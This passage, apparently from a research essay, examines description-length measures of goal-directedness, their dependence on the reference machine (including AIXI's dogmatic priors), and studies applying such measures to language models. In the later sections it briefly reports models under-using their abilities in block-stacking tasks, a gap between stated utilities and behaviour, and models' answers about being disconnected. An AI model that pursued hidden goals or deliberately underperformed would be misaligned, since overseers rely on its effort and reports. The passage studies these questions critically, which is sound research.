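Watching a system for longer helps if the saving grows with the amount of behavior. Describing AlphaGo's policy network as playing to win saved about 3.3 bits per move compared with simply listing its moves. Suppose each of two languages needs 10,000 bits to interpret the other. After subtracting 1,000 bits for the planner, the saving must exceed 20,000 bits before the verdict is guaranteed to hold in both languages, which takes about 63 games.

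Orseau and colleagues note that the bias of a Solomonoff prior quickly vanishes as the observed trajectory gets longer. This holds for predictions of the system's next actions, but not for the choice between agent and device if the devices include every program. In that case, the agent description is shorter than the best device description by at most the length of an interpreter for agents, however long the trajectory, and using a reference machine with that interpreter built in removes the difference.

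### A goal whose name is 0

The theorem doesn't limit how many bits translation between machines can add. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller describes a machine that prints one particular string of a million coin flips when its program is "0". If the program starts with 1, the machine passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine. It can therefore compute anything the ordinary machine can, using programs one bit longer, but the favored string's complexity is one bit instead of about a million.

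The same trick works for goals. A patternless policy on the 100 by 100 grid has a table of 19,998 bits, and its behavior-copying reward is normally about as long. On a machine that prints this reward when the program is "0", the goal takes one bit and a greedy planner might take 50. Together they appear to save almost 20,000 bits over the table. Armstrong and Mindermann's condition that a language be "c-reasonable" is meant to exclude such tricks. It also helps to let the rival description be any program, not just a table, since "0" followed by a few instructions also prints the policy.

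There are few short programs, so a language fixed in advance can give short descriptions to only a few goals. Tailoring the language to a behavior requires seeing the behavior first, so an observer should fix the language before observing.

### How a bad machine ruins AIXI

A bad choice of reference machine does far more harm when an agent acts on its predictions than when it only predicts. In prediction, the choice changes the number of errors on a computable sequence only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that there is no similar guarantee for AIXI, the agent that maximizes expected reward under a Solomonoff prior.

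Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from an ordinary mixture ξ of all computable environments and any computable policy π. It adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν pays zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. The agent then gives ν about 99 percent of its belief. A departure from π can only pay off in the remaining 1 percent, so it is worth less than 0.01. If following π is worth more than that, AIXI follows π. Doing so never corrects the belief, because ν and ξ predict the same observations along the way.

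In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns a third of the maximum. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior keeps to this policy and does worse than random guessing.

A second construction applies to an AIXI that maximizes reward over only its first m steps. The reference machine reads m extra bits at the start of its program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. For example, it swaps "left" and "right" at step 5 if the fifth bit is 1. All settings of these bits are equally likely, so every action has the same expected consequences and every policy is optimal.

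The scrambling machine is easy to recognize as odd because it has no program of m bits or fewer, but the dogmatic machine can look quite ordinary. It runs the ordinary machine's programs with −log2 ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, of π and of ε, plus a constant number of bits. These are all short if π is "do nothing". A translation overhead that would barely reduce a saving of thousands of bits can therefore determine everything AIXI does, because a small change in a description length is a large change in a probability. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that if the complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, the probabilities they give to an environment can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10.

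The same problem affects the intelligence measure that Legg and Hutter built on this prior. It scores a policy by

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the expected reward of π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w_ν is the environment's weight. Leike and Hutter give 99.9 percent of the weight to an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to none. Every policy that starts with the first action then scores above 0.999, and every policy that starts with the second scores below 0.001, whatever it does afterwards. More generally, for any AIXI they can find a machine on which it scores almost zero, and for any computable policy, including "do nothing", a machine on which it comes arbitrarily close to the top score.

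Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Extra exploration would make AIXI less dependent on its prior, but an agent that explores enough has to try actions it expects to go very badly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the Legg-Hutter score as a formal definition of machine intelligence and defends the Solomonoff prior as motivated from first principles. Those principles are a good reason to give simpler environments more weight, but they don't determine which environments are simple.

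### What "only a constant" secures

Kosoy wrote that changing the machine shifts goal-directed intelligence only by a constant, as it does with Kolmogorov complexity, and she contrasted her measure with Legg and Hutter's on this point. The score in ADAM, her later version, is a difference between two complexities, just as savings are, so it changes by at most a + b.

ADAM handles dogmatic priors better than the Legg-Hutter score does, because it treats such a prior as a hypothesis about what the agent believes and counts the bits needed to state it against the score. "Do nothing" can come close to the top Legg-Hutter score on a suitable machine, but its ADAM score can't exceed the length of the policy's description, which is only a few bits, by more than a constant. Kosoy also pointed out that the set of perfectly goal-directed policies, those with an infinite score, is the same on every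 machine.

No computable policy has an infinite score, and any finite score can be brought close to zero by choosing a machine that prints the policy when the program is "0", which makes the policy's complexity one bit. Changing the machine can also raise scores. Suppose a machine prints a constant utility function when the program is "0", and ignores the next million bits of any program that starts with 1. Every policy then takes over a million bits, while the constant utility function takes one. Since any policy satisfies a constant utility function, every policy scores about a million, including one chosen by coin flips.

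These machines are contrived, but a less contrived one can change the verdict on the systems that people most want to classify. A computable paperclip maximizer's score is at most about the length of its code, excluding the test for paperclips. A language with that code built in as a planning instruction removes nearly the whole score. An interpreter for this language, written in a plain one, takes about as many bits as the score itself, so the general rule doesn't guarantee that the verdict stays the same. Measures that count computation are less affected, because a built-in planner still takes time to run. This holds only if the machine can't run the whole search in a single step.

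Theorists often deal with this dependence on the reference machine by asserting only what holds on every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice in algorithmic information theory, and counts a claim as a prediction of its own theory only if it doesn't depend on the machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concedes that a universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine, but proves its main theorem about that prior for all machines. By this standard, a theorist can assert that the saving over a table grows without limit as the grid grows, but not that a particular robot on a particular 5 by 5 grid is goal-directed.

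### Looking for a natural machine

If one machine were the natural choice, small savings would also be meaningful. Müller looked for such a machine by comparing how easily machines emulate each other. The machine with the favored string can emulate the ordinary one using one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to do the reverse, so unnatural machines should be hard to emulate.

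To turn this into a definition, Müller used the fact that feeding a machine one bit turns it into another machine, whose program is the rest of the input. Choosing each bit by coin flip produces a random walk from machine to machine, which Müller restricted to universal machines. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, that share could serve as the machine's natural weight. Averaging over machines with these weights would give a complexity that doesn't depend on any single machine.

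Müller proved that no such shares exist. The proof uses an infinite series of universal machines, in which the nth machine reads n bits. If the bits are all zeros, the machine turns into an ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so a walk that reaches the first has about a 29 percent chance of never leaving. Stable shares do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one particular machine whenever a particular word appears in the input, but somebody has to choose that machine and word.

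Müller argues that every other attempt must fail, because people can rename the objects that strings describe. On the grid, we could swap the strings for "head for the target" and some patternless policy and leave all other strings alone. If every machine makes this swap at the end of each computation, the machines still emulate each other exactly as before, so no rule that uses only these relations can determine which of the two policies is simple. The argument is convincing against purely mathematical rules, but weaker against an observer who has other reasons to prefer an encoding. For example, the observer might record a robot's moves by its position because nearby cells usually call for similar moves.

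Averaging over machines with weights chosen in some other way doesn't help. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that a weighted mixture of the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines is equivalent to the Solomonoff prior of some single machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. However, the mixture can learn, because data shifts its weights toward machines that predicted the data well. An observer who had already described many familiar systems could use them to choose the language for the next one. That language would reflect the observer's experience, which is less than Müller hoped for but better than an arbitrary choice.

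Another proposal accepts only machines with short interpreters to and from a reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the choice to the reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts that and proposes agreeing on one machine as a Schelling point, a choice people can converge on because it stands out. Everyone may still write programs in a favorite language, as long as they count the interpreter's length. If the two observers of the 5 by 5 grid agreed on the plain language, the first would have to count the planner built into their own language and would give up the claim that the robot is goal-directed. If they agreed on the language with the built-in planner, the second observer would accept that claim instead.

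### Defect or frame of reference

One objection is that a property that depends on the observer's language belongs to a perspective and isn't an objective feature of the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes this objection to Abel and colleagues, who argue that agency depends on a frame of reference. The paper instead proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest class.

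Abel and colleagues regard the dependence as unavoidable, because an observer has to choose a frame before judging whether a system has a goal or adapts its behavior. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if "set the room to 20 degrees" counts as one. Some further principle has to rule out such goals, and Occam's razor is one candidate they list. In a compression measure, the reference machine is part of that principle, just as the choice of variables is part of MEG. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive or explanatory usefulness as a possible standard.

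Orseau and colleagues likewise say that their probability that a system is an agent reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge, and they suggest that the prior could even depend on how much the observer can compute. An observer with a fast planner and little knowledge of mechanics may have good reason to explain a system by its goals where an engineer would use a circuit diagram.

A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because any observer can convert another's figure. Description lengths can be converted between reference machines in a similar way, but only to within a range set by the lengths of the programs that translate between the machines. The choice of machine is therefore a serious problem when a utility function and planner save fewer bits than that range, and almost harmless when they save many more.

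Someone who sees relativity as a defect must hold that one of the observers of the 5 by 5 grid is wrong, and must either find the natural language that shows which one or give up description length as the test. Someone who expects relativity will instead ask both observers to state their languages, then compare how much the goal shortens the description with the length of a translation between the languages. On the 5 by 5 grid, the observers agree about everything the robot does and about the length of each description in each language, so they have nothing left to discover about the robot. On the 100 by 100 grid, the goal shortens the description in both languages, so an observer who uses either one and denies this has made a mistake that the other can point out.

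## Applying the measures to trained networks

To apply any of these measures to a trained network, an observer needs a model of the network's environment, a planner that runs in a practical amount of time, a set of candidate utility functions, and a rival description that doesn't refer to goals. All four are available for a robot on a grid. A chatbot's environment, however, includes the people who read its replies, and nobody has a model of them that a planner could search. The search would also be impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^94 possible replies of 20 tokens. Nobody has a list of the goals a chatbot might have, either.

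A network's weights completely specify its behavior, so they provide a direct description to compare with a goal description. LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, has about seven billion weights, which take about 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. This is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest direct description, and no general method gives a useful lower bound. If a goal description of LLaMA took a billion bits, it would be far shorter than the weights, but someone might later compress the weights to half a billion bits. Practical measures therefore compare the goal description with a limited class of alternatives, and the result depends on which class is used.

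### Random rewards against random policies

Xu and Rivera made an early attempt to get from the definitions to real networks. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π with a uniform draw from all deterministic policies in place of the device mixture:

G(π) = P(π | optimal for a random reward) / P(π | drawn at random).

In the first version, each transition between states gets its own reward, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. As with agents and devices, the logarithm of G is the difference between two code lengths. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4^10 policies, about a million, so specifying the policy π with a table takes 20 bits. If random rewards lead to π once in 2^15 draws, specifying it through a reward function takes 15 bits. This saves 5 bits, so G is 32. The 15 bits include the choice of reward function, because they are calculated from the share of all reward functions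 that lead to π.

The first version treats all reward functions as equally complex. The second uses sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity and samples reward functions that are zero or nearly zero on most transitions. The third compares sparse rewards with dense ones to see how simple a policy's reward is, given that the policy is optimal for some reward function.

Nobody can compute the numerator by going through all reward functions, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and draws a policy from random rewards if it lands heads, and directly from all policies if it lands tails. Let q be the probability that a given policy came from heads. By Bayes' rule,

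q = P(π | reward) / [ P(π | reward) + P(π | random) ],

and rearranging gives G = q / (1 − q). A classifier that learns to guess how the coin landed therefore yields G without any search for the policy's reward. If it is 97 percent sure of heads, G is about 32.

This works well only for small savings. A saving of 100 bits corresponds to a q within 2^−100 of 1, and no classifier trained on 10,000 examples can be that well calibrated. Xu and Rivera expected values of q to cluster near 0 and 1 and suggested a chain of comparisons, for example sparse rewards against dense ones and dense ones against random policies. The ratios multiply, so the savings in bits add, and a chain could in principle measure a large saving if each comparison in it is small enough to estimate.

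### What the classifiers learned

The main experiment used 10,000 randomly generated decision problems with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Actions were deterministic, and in every state at least one action left the agent where it was. Half of the policies were random, and the other half were optimal for rewards placed on a random number of transitions. That number was chosen uniformly from one to the total number of transitions, so on average about half of the transitions carried a reward, which is not very sparse.

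The best single predictor of an optimal policy was how rarely it stayed in place. The second best was the number of other states directly reachable from those it visited, and the third was how long it took to settle into a loop. Combining these features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression. Xu and Rivera connect the features to power-seeking, because optimal policies for many different rewards tend to keep options open.

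Another explanation doesn't involve goals. If one action in four stays put, a random policy gets stuck in a quarter of the states, while an optimal one stays only where staying is rewarded. The rule "pick any action that moves" already saves 0.42 bits per state, or about 4 bits over ten states. A policy drawn by this rule has no destination, but these features would make it look goal-directed.

The classifiers could not reliably tell sparse rewards from dense ones. Problems with less structure caused further trouble. When Xu and Rivera gave the actions random results and drew 10,000 reward functions, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, about as often as it would in 10,000 uniform draws from a million policies. Optimizing a random reward was therefore almost the same as picking a policy at random, which left the measure nothing to detect.

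In an appendix, Xu and Rivera tested the method in Taxi, a standard reinforcement-learning task in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, so writing a policy as a table takes about 1,290 bits. They trained 50 policies on random rewards in all states and 50 on rewards in about 1 percent of states. Graph neural networks learned to tell the two groups apart with a test loss below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

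They then tried their classifiers on other policies. The classifiers correctly rated policies trained on the task's real reward as goal-directed when the alternative was a random policy. But when the experimenters replaced about half of the actions that left these policies in place with ones that move, the altered policies scored higher than the originals. In another test, they changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings barely changed. Even swapping the actions in pairs, which in Taxi exchanges north with south and east with west, made no difference as long as a policy that stayed put still did so.

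Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive and suspect that the classifiers measured how often a policy stays put. Their suspicion seems right, and it is a serious problem for the method, because a taxi that drives the wrong way at every turn shouldn't score the same as one that delivers its passenger. The derivation of G is sound, but it applies to a classifier that uses everything about the policy and the environment. A classifier that relies on a single feature estimates only how much more common that feature is among optimal policies.

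### Sparse training signals in a language model

The last experiment replaces policies and rewards with loss functions. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained some copies on every token of each solution, to stand in for a dense reward, and others on only one or ten random tokens, to stand in for a sparse one. They then trained a classifier to identify the kind of training from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

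On copies fine-tuned with a different set of problems, Orca-Math, the classifier ranked the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token copies and then the densely trained ones. Its accuracy was over 70 percent for the dense loss. It also gave the label "sparse" about 66 percent of the time to a model trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

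The ranking shows that sparse training has a detectable effect that carries over to new data, but not that the effect has anything to do with goals. The one-token loss, averaged over the random choice of token, equals the loss over all tokens, so both train the network toward the same objective, predicting the next token of the solution. They differ in how much information each update carries and how noisy it is. In the small decision problems, by contrast, sparse and dense rewards were different goals with different optimal policies. A copy trained on all tokens but with noisier or fewer updates would be a useful control. If the classifier also classified that copy as sparse, it would be detecting the amount of training signal. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may have picked up quirks of the fine-tuning process, and they tested it on only one kind of model.

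### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

Instead of looking for a reward behind a network's behavior, an observer can ask a language model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. Each question offered two outcomes and asked for the better one, with the order swapped in half the cases. They then fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

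P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fit improved with model size. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

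The method doesn't count the length of the utility function, but we can estimate it. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a table of the preferred outcome in each pair takes 124,750 bits. A ranking of the outcomes takes 3,767 bits. In a later replication with seven models, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. At that accuracy, correcting the errors takes about 39,000 more bits. The ranking and corrections together are about a third the length of the table, and no plausible change of description language would remove a saving that large.

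The ranking, though, compresses a set of answers, and the only "planner" is the rule "name the option with the higher number". A model asked which of two cities has more inhabitants would also give answers that fit a ranking with few cycles, but this wouldn't show that it wants cities to be large. A rival description such as "repeat what most writers would call better" might also account for many of the answers, and the study doesn't compare the ranking with such a rule.

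Two of the experiments in *Utility Engineering* come closer to a test of goals. One used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that lead to two final ones with given probabilities. If a model values the starting situations only for what they lead to, all four utilities can be calculated from two rewards for the final situations. This description uses a planner, though only for a single step. It fitted larger models better, and the fit disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. The other experiment used open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The utilities therefore predict choices beyond the original format, but the model still only states a choice.

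A utility function that fits a model's answers may not describe its actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioral experiments and reports a gap between utility and behavior, even though all 28 rankings had passed the accuracy check. By the compression account, a utility function that fits the answers but not the actions is a good description of the answers only.

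A single ranking may not be enough even for the answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether violations of transitivity are just noise around one ranking. The violations remain when the prompt and the order of the options are fixed, and several rankings together predict the choices better than one. They do not necessarily shorten the description, because each added ranking must also be described. With 500 outcomes, a second ranking adds 3,767 bits, or 0.03 bits per pair. It offsets this if it raises accuracy from 94.4 to about 95.1 percent and a short rule determines which ranking applies to each pair. Listing the applicable ranking pair by pair would cancel the saving.

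Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for amounts of money instead of choices. If a model says that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also say that $10 would compensate the person for getting the second item instead of the first. The answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function could summarize them faithfully. The judgments concern the preferences of a person the model is assisting, so they don't directly contradict the finding about the models' own choices. But they show that a good ranking can coexist with inconsistent amounts.

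A ranking with a free number for each outcome can fit many odd choices. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) leaves less room for this by building ladders of seven statements, ordered in advance from least to most choiceworthy, and comparing each one with the same 30 statements. A coherent model should choose each ladder statement at least as often as the one below it. Since the order is already fixed, no bits are needed to state it, and revising the ranking can't explain away a failure.

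### Using abilities toward a stated goal

If a prompt states the goal, an observer can skip the search for utilities and ask how well the model pursues it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* defines a score for this,

GD = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random),

where each term is an average result. If random towers are 15 centimeters tall on average, a model that used all its abilities would reach 17 and the model actually reaches 16.5, the score is 0.75.

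The tasks involve three to five simulated blocks whose heights the model can measure, with an error of about 10 percent each time. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To find out what the model can do, the experimenters first ask it only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and picks the two blocks that look tallest. In other tasks, the model must build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text interrupts the work.

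The experimenters tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

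This score is a better guide to a model's effort than description length, which is more useful for judging whether the behavior has a goal's structure at all. Suppose a model measures every block exactly once and then builds the best tower according to those readings. The goal and the rule "measure once" predict nearly everything it does, so by description length it is highly goal-directed. Its score is still below 1 because more measurements would have given a taller tower. A model could also score near 1 despite long stretches of unpredictable but harmless actions, which would make its behavior take longer to describe.

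The comparison also assumes that the model's only goal is the one in the prompt. A model trained to keep its outputs short may stop measuring for that reason. The paper acknowledges that such a background goal could conflict with careful block stacking, in which case a low score would reflect two competing goals.

Arghal and colleagues also state the goal in the prompt in their grid experiments, but they compare each move with a shortest-path planner, which allows a rough count of bits. In the version with a useless key, a plain list uses 2 bits for each of GPT-OSS-20B's moves, and describing the moves by their goal saves about 1.8 of them. The savings exceed the length of a 1,000-bit planner after about 570 moves, or six moves in each of the hundred runs. On open grids, however, a short rule could replace the planner. Mazes would be more informative because no short rule could do so there,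 but the model made more mistakes in them, so the evidence for planning is weakest there.

Some of their other results are harder to explain by a simple habit. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping start and goal, did not significantly change performance. A table of moves would have to change in all these cases, while a goal description stays the same. The model also succeeded in every run when it had to fetch a key to open a door to reach the goal.

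Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to decode the model's map of the grid from its activations. The map was coarse but roughly preserved the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. The decoded map helps fill in the missing model of the environment, because an observer who uses it for planning can treat some moves as sensible responses to a false belief instead of encoding them as errors. But including the map makes the description longer, and the map wouldn't explain the moves if the probe were flexible enough to produce whatever map fit them.

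### Recovering a reward from outputs

An advantage of inverse reinforcement learning is that experimenters can train a network on a known reward and compare it with the reward they recover. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then fitted a reward as a weighted sum of the features a model computes from a text, choosing weights that score non-toxic sentences higher than toxic ones.

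The fitted rewards classified toxicity with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues then used them to train fresh copies of the models. For the 70-million-parameter model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 percent to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent under the original reward. The fitted reward worked in place of the original in training, so it had captured something useful about it.

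It's less clear that the reward describes the trained model's behavior. The reward was fitted using toxic and non-toxic sentences from a public dataset, and a classifier can learn to separate these whatever the model's goals are. The model does affect the result, since accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50 percent when its original training had gone badly. But a model can have good features for recognizing toxic text without having a goal of avoiding it.

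The length of the reward depends on whether the observer has to describe the features as well as their weights. The smaller model computes 512 features, so the weights take about 8,000 bits. Describing the features requires describing the network that computes them, which takes over a billion bits. If the observer has to describe both, the reward is longer than the policy it was meant to shorten. If the observer doesn't have to describe the features, just as some observers earlier didn't have to describe the planner, the reward takes only the 8,000 bits for the weights.

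The fitting produced a different reward in each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards performed about equally well, although some mainly penalized toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it gives developers a choice. But it also makes it harder to tell what a model is pursuing, which is a milder form of the ambiguity of planner-reward pairs.

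Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They treat a whole reply as one action, which avoids planning over tokens, and model the chance that the reply of the trained model has the higher reward than the reply of an untrained baseline. The fitting maximizes

(expected log-probability of the observed preferences) − KL(q || p),

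where p is a bell-shaped prior centered on zero for every weight, and q is the distribution after seeing the data. This is very close to a description-length test. With its sign reversed, the quantity is the length in nats of a code for the preferences, and the divergence KL is the part that pays for the reward's weights.

For 1,000 pairs of replies, listing which reply in each pair came from the trained model takes 1,000 bits. If a reward picks the correct reply in 90 percent of the pairs, correcting its errors takes 469 bits. If its weights take another 300 bits, the total is 769, which is shorter than the list. A reward that matched every quirk of the data would need more precise weights, and the total could then be no shorter than the list. Bou and colleagues use the distribution over rewards for other purposes, mainly to check that uncertainty about the reward shrinks with more evidence.

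Even a successful test of this kind would cover only a small part of the behavior, because it encodes which of two replies came from the trained model and not the replies themselves. That takes one bit per pair, while recording a 20-token reply might take 60 bits even with a good language model as the code.

Rewards written as programs would make the counting simpler. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose reward functions as executable code and improve them step by step until they fit an expert's behavior. The paper tests this on simulated robots, small grid tasks and operating Android phones. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did well against imitation learning, which copies the expert's behavior directly. This comparison is of performance, but one could also compare the length of the reward's code with that of the shortest imitating policy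 of equal accuracy. If the reward calls a library function to recognize phone screens, the code length would have to include the library.

### Consistent errors and random ones

A goal can also fail to describe a network because the network behaves differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different on each attempt. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

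error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. The model's error-incoherence is the share of its error due to variance.

The split matters because it affects description length. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions 30 times each. It is right 70 percent of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If its answers vary at random between attempts, an observer who knows the correct answers needs about 4,070 bits to record all 3,000 responses. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, the observer needs to record only one answer per question, which takes about 136 bits.

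Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was more incoherent although accuracy was similar. Sonnet 4 responded differently on nearly every attempt when asked an open question about being disconnected.

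Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Error-incoherence can't establish that conclusion, because it measures the random share of error, while the length of a description depends on the amount of randomness. If a larger model reduces total error from 40 to 10 and the random part from 20 to 8, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent, even though the larger model's behavior is more predictable from the goal. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained to imitate a procedure that moves downhill on a bowl-shaped function, where the goal and the planner are both known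 exactly. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, and they ended up closer to the minimum but with a larger share of random error.

Bias isn't evidence of a wrong goal, either. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question most likely has a false belief about chemistry. The tests also leave out the case that worries many safety researchers most, in which developers reward the wrong thing and the model learns it well. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks contain little of this and say it could become the main source of error as the other two shrink.

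Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. The average of 32 attempts can therefore be far easier to describe by a goal than any single attempt. Whether this helps in practice depends on the task, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be averaged once the agent has taken them.

The studies differ in how they treat the parts of a goal description:

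| Study | Counts the utility's length | Planner | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Rivera, small problems | Through the share of rewards that fit | Optimal | Uniformly random policies |
| Mazeika and colleagues | No | Picks the option with higher utility | None apart from chance |
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | No, the prompt states the goal | Full use of the model's measured abilities | Random actions |
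| Arghal and colleagues | No, the prompt states the goal | Shortest path | None |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | No | Reinforcement learning on the fitted reward | None |
| Bou and colleagues | Yes, for the weights but not the features | One noisy choice between whole replies | None apart from chance |
| Hägele and colleagues | No | None, only a correct answer | None |

Chance is an easy baseline to beat, and a mixture of simple mechanical rules, like the one Orseau and colleagues used for their triangle, would be a more demanding test. Someone could already write such a mixture for the grid and block tasks.

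### Goals in the prompt and outcomes made of text

Each new prompt can give the same network a different goal. This resembles Campolo's procedure, which reads the layout of a maze and returns a reward for the exit. For a language model, the short goal "do what the prompt asks" might describe a huge variety of behavior. But working out what an English prompt asks for takes a large program, and the best ones available are language models. An observer who has to include that program needs a goal description about as long as the network, while one who already has a language model needs only a few words. The lengths of their descriptions could differ by a hundred billion bits, far more than for the observers who disagreed about the 5 by 5 grid.

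The network's own goals, if it has any, would be whatever stays the same when the prompt changes. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys may be a small example. Asking a model about its preferences to find larger goals also gives it a task, which is to answer the question. Replying "A" only produces the letter A. It doesn't bring about the kayak or the fall in poverty described in the question, so the fitted utility concerns outcomes that the model's action doesn't affect.

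For ordinary text, the action and the outcome are the same thing, which is why MacDermott and colleagues saw little point in measuring goal-directedness toward a model's own output. The usual method of training on human feedback makes the difficulty exact. It maximizes a reward R minus β times the divergence from the original model, and its ideal result is

π(reply) ∝ π_original(reply) × exp( R(reply) / β ).

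For any trained model π that gives positive probability to the same replies as the original model π_original, the reward β log(π / π_original) makes π exactly optimal. This is the behavior-copying reward again, and describing it takes as many bits as describing the difference between the two models.

The formula can also be used to test whether a reward describes the trained model more briefly than its weights do. An observer who already has the original model can describe the trained one by a reward, with the formula as the planner, or by a list of the changes to the weights. If fine-tuning changed four million weights, the list takes 64 million bits at 16 bits each. A program that scores politeness and accuracy might take only 10,000 bits, but it would predict the replies less well, so recording them would take extra bits. The reward is the better description if the program and those extra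 bits total less than 64 million bits. The observer would have to estimate the formula from samples, because evaluating it over all possible replies is impossible.

Agents that act through text are easier cases. A coding agent writes a program, and separate tests check whether it works. Many different programs pass the same tests, so the goal "pass the tests" does little to shorten a description of the code. The goal is much more useful for predicting when the agent revises its code and when it stops.
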